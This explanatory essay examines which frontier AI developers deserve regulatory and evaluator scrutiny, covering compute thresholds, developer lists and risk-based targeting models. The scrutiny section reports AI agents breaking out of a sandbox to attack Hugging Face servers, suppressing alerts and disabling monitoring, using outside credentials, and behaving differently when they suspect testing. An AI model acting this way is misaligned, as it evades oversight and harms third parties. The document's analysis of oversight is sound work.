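# Which frontier AI developers deserve governance and safety scrutiny, and why

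## What a frontier AI developer is, and what scrutiny means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract, answer a medical question and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems each did one job. In late 2026, about fifteen companies in the United States, China and Europe could arguably be called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Scrutiny means that outside regulators, evaluators, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine these companies' models, safety practices and conduct. These examiners have limited time and often limited access, so they have to choose which companies to watch, partly based on what they take "frontier"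 to mean.

Many people call these companies "labs", a habit from the years when OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google) mostly published research. Some writers now prefer "company" because they think "lab" hides the commercial motives of a business with hundreds of millions of users, hired lobbyists and tens of billions of dollars from investors. The choice of word also matters in practice, because someone examining a company will want to know who can overrule the safety team as well as what the experiments found.

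### How companies make and release a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. After that, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards the successes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

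In November 2026, Elon Musk publicly described these stages for Grok 4.8, an unreleased model from his company xAI. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* reproduces his post. He wrote that pre-training was finished, the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning, reinforcement learning was under way, and test results were starting to improve. He planned a limited rollout for later that week. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) pointed out that he gave no scores that outsiders could check.

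Developers release models in three main ways. They can offer a model to the public through an app such as ChatGPT. They can offer it to other businesses through an API (application programming interface), which lets those businesses' software send requests to the developer's servers for a fee. In both cases the developer keeps the parameters and can monitor use, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. The third way is to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model or stop people from removing its safeguards, but outsiders can study it without asking permission.

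A developer's public product may offer only part of what its underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outsider who tests only Fable therefore learns little about what the underlying model can do in cybersecurity and biology.

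### What training compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

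Lawmakers like training compute because capability tends to rise with it and because it is much easier to measure than capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that regulators can measure and verify training compute, that companies have difficulty manipulating it, and that developers can estimate it before a training run starts, so they know in advance whether a rule will apply.

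The same paper identifies a weakness in compute rules, which is that they use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Better algorithms can produce a highly capable model with fewer operations, so that model may fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold can also capture models that aren't at the frontier, because growing budgets and cheaper chips allow more models to exceed it. Sexton cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, in which at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 but only a handful had passed 10^26. Epoch projects that 239 models will exceed the higher figure by 2030, and it is unlikely that all of them would be at the frontier. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, which can change its test scores considerably.

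### Four meanings of "frontier"

People usually use "the frontier" to mean the AI models that score best on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability. A strict ranking by score is fragile. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, only at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62. Google claims that its Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and placed third, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which also lists eight releases from four companies in ten days. With scores this close and new models arriving this fast, it makes more sense to define the frontier as a range of performance than as the top few ranks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as frontier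 any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

"Frontier" can also refer to the developers with the largest training runs. Companies seldom publish the size of their runs, so outsiders have to estimate it, which makes this definition less exact than it sounds. The term can also refer to the developers that spend the most, counting data centres, salaries and failed experiments as well as the final training run. Spending can give early warning of a company that has not yet released anything. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product.

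Finally, statutes define the frontier, usually with a compute threshold (10^25 FLOP in the European Union, 10^26 in California and New York) and sometimes with a revenue test. Of the four definitions, only this one creates legal duties.

Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, shows how much the meanings of "frontier" can differ. It released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, and TecAdmin, a small technology site, describes the model as "frontier-class". That label is not a test result, but the model is plausibly within a year of the best. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them for any one token, and the rule of thumb for training compute counts only these active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for Qwen3 in 2025, pre-training took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would have required about 235 trillion tokens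 or a great deal of additional reinforcement learning. On this rough estimate, the model is above the European compute threshold and well below the American one, and its training run is several times smaller than the largest runs of mid-2025.

Ranking developers by spending would produce a different list again. In February 2025 Alibaba announced about $53 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Amazon planned roughly $100 billion of capital spending for 2025 alone. But Sexton's May 2026 list of seven frontier models includes no model from either company.

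Capability seems the right place to start when deciding which developers to examine, because most of the dangers specific to frontier models come from what they can do. Compute and spending are more useful as signs that a developer is about to reach the frontier.

### The developers in late 2026

The top entries on the list come from the companies' own November announcements. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's frontier model for the hardest projects, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announces the release of Google's most capable reasoning model to developers, businesses and consumers. The entries for Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek follow Sexton's list from May, so newer versions may have replaced the models named there. The list gives only a model family when a company releases new versions too often for a version number to stay current.

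| Developer | Country | Latest main model or family | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | App and API |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | App and API; Mythos for vetted organisations |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | App and API |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | US | Grok 4.8 (in training on 10 November 2026) | Limited rollout planned |
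| Meta | US | Muse Spark (April 2026) | App; earlier Llama models open-weight |
| Microsoft | US | MAI family | Microsoft products and API |
| Amazon | US | Nova family | API |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron family | Open weights |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Open weights and API |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | Open weights and API |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | API only; many earlier Qwen models open-weight |
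| Z.ai | China | GLM family | Open weights and API |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi family | Open weights and API |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo family | Open weights and API |
| Safe Superintelligence | US and Israel | None at its 2024 founding | Founders planned no product before superintelligence |

Several of these companies also sell their rivals' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, trains Grok but also offers OpenAI's models in its coding tool, Grok Build, under an agreement covered in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (bdnews24, 2026). A company can therefore have much more power over AI than the rank of its own best model suggests. The obvious examples are Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose chips most of the other companies train on.

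### Three kinds of scrutiny

Scrutiny can come from the law, technical evaluators or public critics, and these differ most in what they can force a company to do.

Only legal scrutiny can compel a developer to act. Statutes in the European Union, California and New York require developers to publish certain documents or report incidents, and public authorities can investigate and sue. For example, California is suing OpenAI over an incident in July 2026, when the company's AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated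 Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the requested penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 such incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, although a court might count them differently. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

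Technical evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three outside groups tested the underlying model: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (a non-profit that studies how well AI systems work on their own) and Frontier Design. The company generally decides whether such groups get access. Brundage and colleagues write that access to non-public information depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the lowest to be the best that current practice achieves. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

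They also want auditors to examine whole companies, including how staff use models internally and how managers make safety decisions. The Hugging Face attack supports this. It happened during testing, and one of the two models involved was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An evaluator who looked only at OpenAI's public products could not have examined that model.

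Test results are hard to interpret even when an evaluator has good access. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reported. This apparent improvement is hard to assess because the new models also produced remarks about possibly being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same doubt applies to an outside evaluator's results.

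Anyone can criticize a developer publicly, but criticism can't force the developer to do anything. When it works, it does so by reaching customers, employees, investors and legislators. For example, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned", meaning that it pursues something other than what its user wants, and judged most of the feedback on it negative. This is less rigorous evidence than a controlled test because it draws on users' impressions of a released product, but it arrives within days and can reveal faults that benchmarks miss.

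In practice, these kinds of scrutiny support one another. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that published no such reports would have given him less to cite.

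## The reasons for scrutinising one company more than another

Regulators in older industries have long had to decide whom to inspect first. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). A list of fifteen frontier developers is much shorter, but these companies change their models every few weeks.

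OSHA tends to send inspectors to workplaces with bad injury records. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA allocated some inspections at random, which allowed a fair comparison between inspected workplaces and the rest. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The paper estimates that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted the largest reduction, and nearly as many by inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) explains that a bad record may be out of date, and that the most dangerous workplace may not be the one that an inspection improves most.

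Black and Baldwin (2010) use two imaginary companies in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* to illustrate the difference between how much risk a company presents and how much of it enforcement can remove. Under risk-based regulation, a regulator scores each firm, usually by multiplying the probability of harm by its size, and concentrates on the highest scores. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk and Millco 80, so Scatterco comes first. But Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement would reduce its risk by only 20 units. The same money would remove 60 units at Millco, whose managers take instruction well.

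Black and Baldwin call a firm's willingness to change "amenability" and want regulators to assess it separately from risk. Raising a firm's risk score because it resists change sends inspectors where they achieve the least for their money, while lowering the score shows firms that they can reduce scrutiny by resisting.

### How much harm a company could cause

Model capability is the most obvious reason to watch a company. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal, and nobody has experience with a model that is better than all earlier ones. Toner and Fist, summarising an early series of workshops on frontier regulation, wanted regulation to focus on the uncertainty about advanced models and to begin by helping governments learn more about what developers were building.

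Evaluators measure capability with benchmarks and tests for particular dangerous skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider such tests a promising way to decide which developers should have extra duties. But the results arrive only after the developer has built the model, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter.

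Capability scores mislead when people read them as risk scores. They leave out, for instance, how well a company protects its model from theft and what it lets the model do internally. They can also understate the model's capabilities if the evaluator had access only to a restricted public version.

The number of users is a better guide to everyday harms than to catastrophic ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, the damage grows with the number of conversations. But someone planning a biological attack needs only one account, so user numbers are a poor guide to that risk.

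European law already uses reach in this way. Under the AI Act, regulators can take into account whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and the Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters, since a model that helps decide who gets a job or a home can do serious harm with relatively few users. Black and Baldwin report that Britain's Office of Fair Trading similarly ranked home debt collection as high-impact because of the kind of harm abusive collectors do, whatever their effect on the wider system.

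User counts can leave out many of the people who use a model. A company's figure for its own app excludes people who use the model through another business's software, and the developer of an open-weight model may have no idea how many people run it.

### How likely it is that something is wrong

Black and Baldwin distinguish the risk inherent in a firm's business from the risk that depends on the firm's management and controls. For a frontier developer, evidence about control includes its incident record, the tests it ran before a release, and its safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Regulators have disagreed about how much weight to give this kind of evidence. Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied a firm's score for management and control by three to encourage firms to improve, while the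 Environment Agency for England and Wales gave management relatively little weight.

Written policies are easy to collect but unreliable, since a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. Incident counts can be unfair to careful companies. OpenAI could tell California about more than 80 losses of control because it had noticed them, whereas a company with poor monitoring might honestly report none. Reporting is patchy even where the law requires it, as Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with adverse reactions to vaccines. An examiner should find out how a company detects failures before counting the ones it reports.

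Secrecy lets failings last longer. Heyes (1994) modelled firms that invest in being hard to inspect. In one example, American environmental inspectors had to conduct at least their first rounds from outside a factory's fence. If their instruments became less accurate with distance, the owner could hinder them by buying more land. A frontier developer could similarly hinder evaluators by giving them only a few days with a new model, or by refusing to let them see how its own staff use it.

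Some secrecy is legitimate. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential, so they want independent auditors to see them privately. They also worry that outsiders who rely on what a company publishes can't tell whether it softened or withheld bad results. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a company loses little or nothing commercially by publishing what its competitors already know. A company that withholds even this information probably deserves more suspicion than one that protects a new training method.

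Broken promises matter because so much of AI safety still depends on voluntary commitments. To measure them, a researcher needs a dated list of each company's promises and a judgement on whether it kept them. It makes more sense to look at promises that were specific enough to break, and at how much depended on them, than simply to count the broken ones. A simple count would favour companies that promise nothing, or that promise something too vague to break. Announcing a change of policy in advance, with reasons, is also less serious than quietly missing a deadline.

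Scrutinising a developer more closely after it breaks a promise might deter it from breaking another. In a model by Harrington (1988), a regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one more often, with heavier fines. Firms caught breaking the rules go into the stricter group and can leave it by complying. The prospect of joining that group gives a firm a reason to comply even when a single fine is small. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in a laboratory and found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts. A developer that breaks a promise should probably get closer scrutiny for a while, but the threat of that scrutiny won't make every developer keep its promises.

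### Whether scrutiny would make a difference

Examiners achieve little at a company that ignores them. The best evidence that a company will respond is how it handled problems that outsiders reported earlier, including whether its fixes lasted. Black and Baldwin observe that a firm may at first hide problems from inspectors but cooperate once they find one. They also warn that a firm that manages risk well may still resent interference.

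In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that a regulator should adjust its pressure to a firm's behaviour. They recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates while the firm does, punishes it for cheating, and forgives it when it starts to comply again. They arrange the possible responses in an "enforcement pyramid", with persuasion at the wide base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. They expect most cases to end near the base because firms know that the regulator can go further. A regulator that can only close a company down has less influence, since everyone knows that it will rarely dare to do so.

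This advice comes partly from game theory and partly from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He met managers who sometimes put profit first and at other times obeyed expensive rules even when they had almost no chance of being punished for breaking them. A regulator that always punished these managers would have insulted them when they were trying to behave responsibly, but one that only used persuasion would have let them cheat when they were thinking about money. Friendly inspectors also received more tip-offs from staff. The evidence that tall pyramids work is weaker. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

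How responsive a company is depends on who applies the pressure. Critics and evaluators cannot compel a developer to act, but they can help regulators. In *Responsive regulation*, a short summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that money will corrupt regulation unless third parties take part in it.

A company's influence on its rivals is another reason to watch it, because scrutiny might then improve several companies at once. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a government can sometimes regulate one firm and rely on competition to constrain the others. If it caps the dominant firm's price, smaller rivals will struggle to charge more. They suggest that regulating part of an industry could also increase safety, but their case is theoretical and they did not measure the effect. The effect may well be weaker for safety than for price, because customers can see a price but usually can't see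 how carefully a developer tested its model. Braithwaite also claims that industry leaders can raise their own standards and then get lagging companies to raise theirs.

Companies also influence the law, by lobbying or by setting an example that legislators copy. Researchers can add up lobbying budgets and compare a statute's wording with a company's earlier policies, but neither measure is very good. A lobbying budget can cover work for stricter rules, against them, and on unrelated subjects such as tax. Two companies may adopt similar policies in response to the same incident, without either copying the other.

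### A simple model

These reasons overlap, so a scorecard that awarded points for each would count some of the evidence twice. The following model is only an illustration, but it makes the connections between the reasons clearer:

Value of one unit of scrutiny = stakes × chance of an undiscovered failing × chance that scrutiny corrects it + effect on other companies

One unit might be a month of an evaluator's time. The stakes are the harm a failing would do, on an arbitrary scale, and depend mainly on capability and reach. Weak safety practice and broken promises increase the estimated chance of an undiscovered failing. Secrecy also increases that chance but makes correction less likely, so a secretive company can be a better or worse target for scrutiny than an open one. A company's responsiveness affects the chance of correction, and its influence on rivals and law belongs in the last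 term.

Suppose company A has stakes of 10, a 0.1 chance of an undiscovered failing and a 0.3 chance that scrutiny corrects it. The first unit of scrutiny is worth 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.30 for A. Company B has stakes of 4 and chances of 0.4 and 0.1, so the first unit is worth 4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Suppose also that each further unit applied to the same company is worth half as much as the one before, since examiners usually find the most obvious problems first.

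| Unit spent on the company | A | B | A, with a spillover of 0.05 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.075 | 0.04 | 0.125 |

If scrutinising one company has no effect on the others, the first unit of attention should go to A. A second unit there would be worth 0.15, slightly less than B's first, so B should get the next one. An examiner who continued this way would alternate between them and give them about equal attention, even though A's first unit is worth almost twice as much as B's.

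If each unit spent on A also does 0.05 of good at other companies, A's second unit is worth 0.20, and A should get both of the first two units. The spillover probably shrinks with repetition too, but even if it halved, A's second unit would be worth 0.175, still more than B's first.

The choice of where to spend the second unit is very sensitive to the numbers. It changes if spillover is above 0.01, or if A's chance of an undiscovered failing is 0.11 instead of 0.10, and nobody can estimate that chance to within one percentage point. The choice of A for the first unit is less sensitive, since without any spillover A stays ahead until its chance of a failing falls to about 0.05.

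The chance of correction may be the hardest number to estimate. Black and Baldwin warn that regulators can rarely predict how much an intervention will reduce the risk of rare and unusual events, and the worst AI accidents would be both. An examiner can safely leave this number out only when companies respond to scrutiny in roughly similar ways. In the OSHA study, targeting the most expected injuries worked almost as well as targeting the largest expected reduction. Here, though, leaving out the chance of correction would give B a score of 1.6 and A only 1.0, and the first unit would go to the wrong company.

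An examiner who always follows such estimates will also learn little about companies with low scores. OSHA's random inspections made it possible to learn how to target inspections better, and AI examiners could reserve a little of their time for developers chosen at random. With so few companies, they would learn much less than OSHA did, but they might still find something unexpected. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend lotteries and turn-taking for fairness when a regulator imposes costs on only some of several similar firms. They also worry that a firm with influence over the regulator could get it to burden a competitor.

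### Four hard cases

A company with the most capable model warrants scrutiny even if it also has the best safety practice. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, separate activities that could never do great harm from activities that are low-risk only because somebody controls them well, such as running a power station. A careful leading developer resembles the power station, because new managers or a rushed release could raise its risk quickly. Black and Baldwin advise regulators to ask whether a risk could change materially before the next review, and at a company that releases a new model every few weeks it clearly could. Brundage and colleagues likewise want more demanding audits for the companies closest to the state of the art.

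A careful leading developer is likely to publish more about its own failures than its rivals publish about theirs, but if critics use every admission against it, it has a reason to publish less. Tit-for-tat would mean checking the leader's claims often and thoroughly, but punishing it only when it hid a problem or refused to fix one.

Company B is more like a careless follower, with models some months behind and poor safety work. It scores low mainly because scrutiny has only a 0.1 chance of correcting anything there, but that chance could be much higher for a regulator with legal powers. If it were 0.3, the first unit of scrutiny would be worth 0.48 at B, compared with 0.30 at A. It might therefore make sense for an evaluator who relies on cooperation to start with A and for a regulator to start with B. If everyone avoided B because it was difficult, other companies would learn that they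 could avoid scrutiny by being difficult too.

Being behind also makes a developer safer only temporarily, since it could reach the leader's present capability within a year and still lack the leader's precautions. Small risks can also add up, as Black and Baldwin (2012) show with farms that each release a little effluent into the same river. The risk from each farm looks trivial, but an inspector who looks at the practice across all the farms sees a large one. If several AI developers rely on the same weak safeguard, it may be better to examine that safeguard at all of them than to argue about which company is worst.

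When a company publishes its weights, the best time for scrutiny is before release, while the developer can still delay it or remove a dangerous capability. In the illustrative model, the chance of correcting that version through the developer falls close to zero on release day. After that, outsiders can find failings more easily, and they can still warn users and influence the developer's next release. But they still need the company's help to learn what it tested beforehand and why it decided to publish.

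A company that releases nothing would come last in any ranking by number of users, and it has no public benchmark scores. It could still be dangerous, because staff may use its model internally or someone may steal it. Outsiders may have little information about the company apart from its spending.

The illustrative model is least helpful with this kind of company, because it requires estimates of stakes and failings, and outsiders have no good way to make them. It also leaves out the value of replacing guesses with facts, which could justify a first look that takes little effort. Toner and Fist discussed a registry in which developers would tell a regulator about planned and completed models, including their training compute and security practices. For a company with no product to test, that would be a better starting point than anything an outside evaluator could do alone.

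## How scale and competition decide which companies are at the frontier

Training a frontier model, even one kept secret, takes an enormous amount of computing power. Few companies can pay for that, which is the main reason the list of candidates for scrutiny is short. The list is longer than it would otherwise be because companies with far less money have repeatedly come within months of the leaders.

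### Why so few companies can compete

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although it calls that figure speculative. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts often use as a unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, Grok 4 would have needed about 350 million hours of H100 time, which would cost roughly $700 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would cost about $30 million.

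Besides the final training run, developers pay for many smaller experiments to find out which methods work. These experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity for research and training and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

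The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity that five developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power).

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly cloud companies' |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's |
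| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly cloud companies' |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that their order is close to a guess. Outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models, cloud customers and other AI products. OpenAI's growth is easier to follow because the company has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold over the same period. A rival that matched OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 and added none would have had about 6% as much as OpenAI by the end of 2025.

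Building this hardware takes years and very large sums. The biggest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts. Companies announce capacity well before they build it. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The number of chips that already have power is therefore a better guide than announcements to which companies will reach the frontier next year.

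Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, with the manufacturer Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's estimated total capacity nine months earlier. American export controls limit Chinese developers' purchases of the best chips, though some may get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services.

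Skilled researchers tend to join companies that offer high pay and plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Researchers can also test more ideas at a company with more computing power, so a smaller developer may struggle to keep them even if it matches the pay.

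Frontier AI developers have to pay for the next training run before the last one has earned its money back. According to the same essay, research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. Google and Meta can cover losses with advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors, and could lose both at once if a model falls behind.

### How others catch up

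Capabilities that only the richest companies can produce this year will be much cheaper next year. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The cost of training an equivalent model has probably fallen more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

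The pattern predates the current companies' rivalry. In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You found that only a few models were at the leading edge of training compute at any time, but that once the first model at a given scale had appeared, others followed at an increasing rate. They counted 21 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

Followers save money partly because they know what is possible. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering, and several companies produced their own within months of its release. DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models, and a follower that learns of an improvement still needs months to train a model that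 uses it.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to fine-tune one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34%, so a very small model can't learn everything from the stronger one.

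Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of frontier capabilities with several times less compute. That would not close the gap with the leading companies, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. A company that depends on distillation can't easily build a better model than the one it learns from, and the leading company can slow it down by offering its best model only to selected customers.

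It is uncertain how much the Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which he credits to competent work on data, algorithms and training environments. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Lambert is judging mainly from the strength of the finished model. Only Moonshot could settle the question, by letting an auditor examine its training data.

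Open weights offer a more direct shortcut, because a company can start from another developer's trained model and pay only for the later stages. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites some people in the industry who say that other Chinese developers keep up by building on the base models that DeepSeek publishes. This is hearsay, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai do train large models of their own. But if it is even partly true, several companies could be set back at once if DeepSeek stopped publishing its models.

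A rich parent company can also put an AI developer near the frontier before the developer has any AI revenue. Developers of very large models include TikTok's owner, ByteDance; the Chinese telecoms company Huawei; and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco. Such backing pays for chips but doesn't guarantee a leading model.

### How many developers have passed 10^25 FLOP

The June 2025 count that Sexton cites is still the most recent full one. The underlying list from Epoch AI has 33 models from 12 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, Z.ai, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco. Alibaba is probably a thirteenth, since a later table gives a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for its Qwen3-Max.

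These numbers are uncertain because Epoch AI often inferred a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the company disclosed too little about its training. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It marks ten of the 33 entries as speculative and names another 22 models that it believes are below the compute threshold but could be above it.

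The count is also a poor guide to capability. It includes Aramco but leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is so close to the threshold that the true figure could easily be on either side.

### How often the lead changes

Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 led it for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

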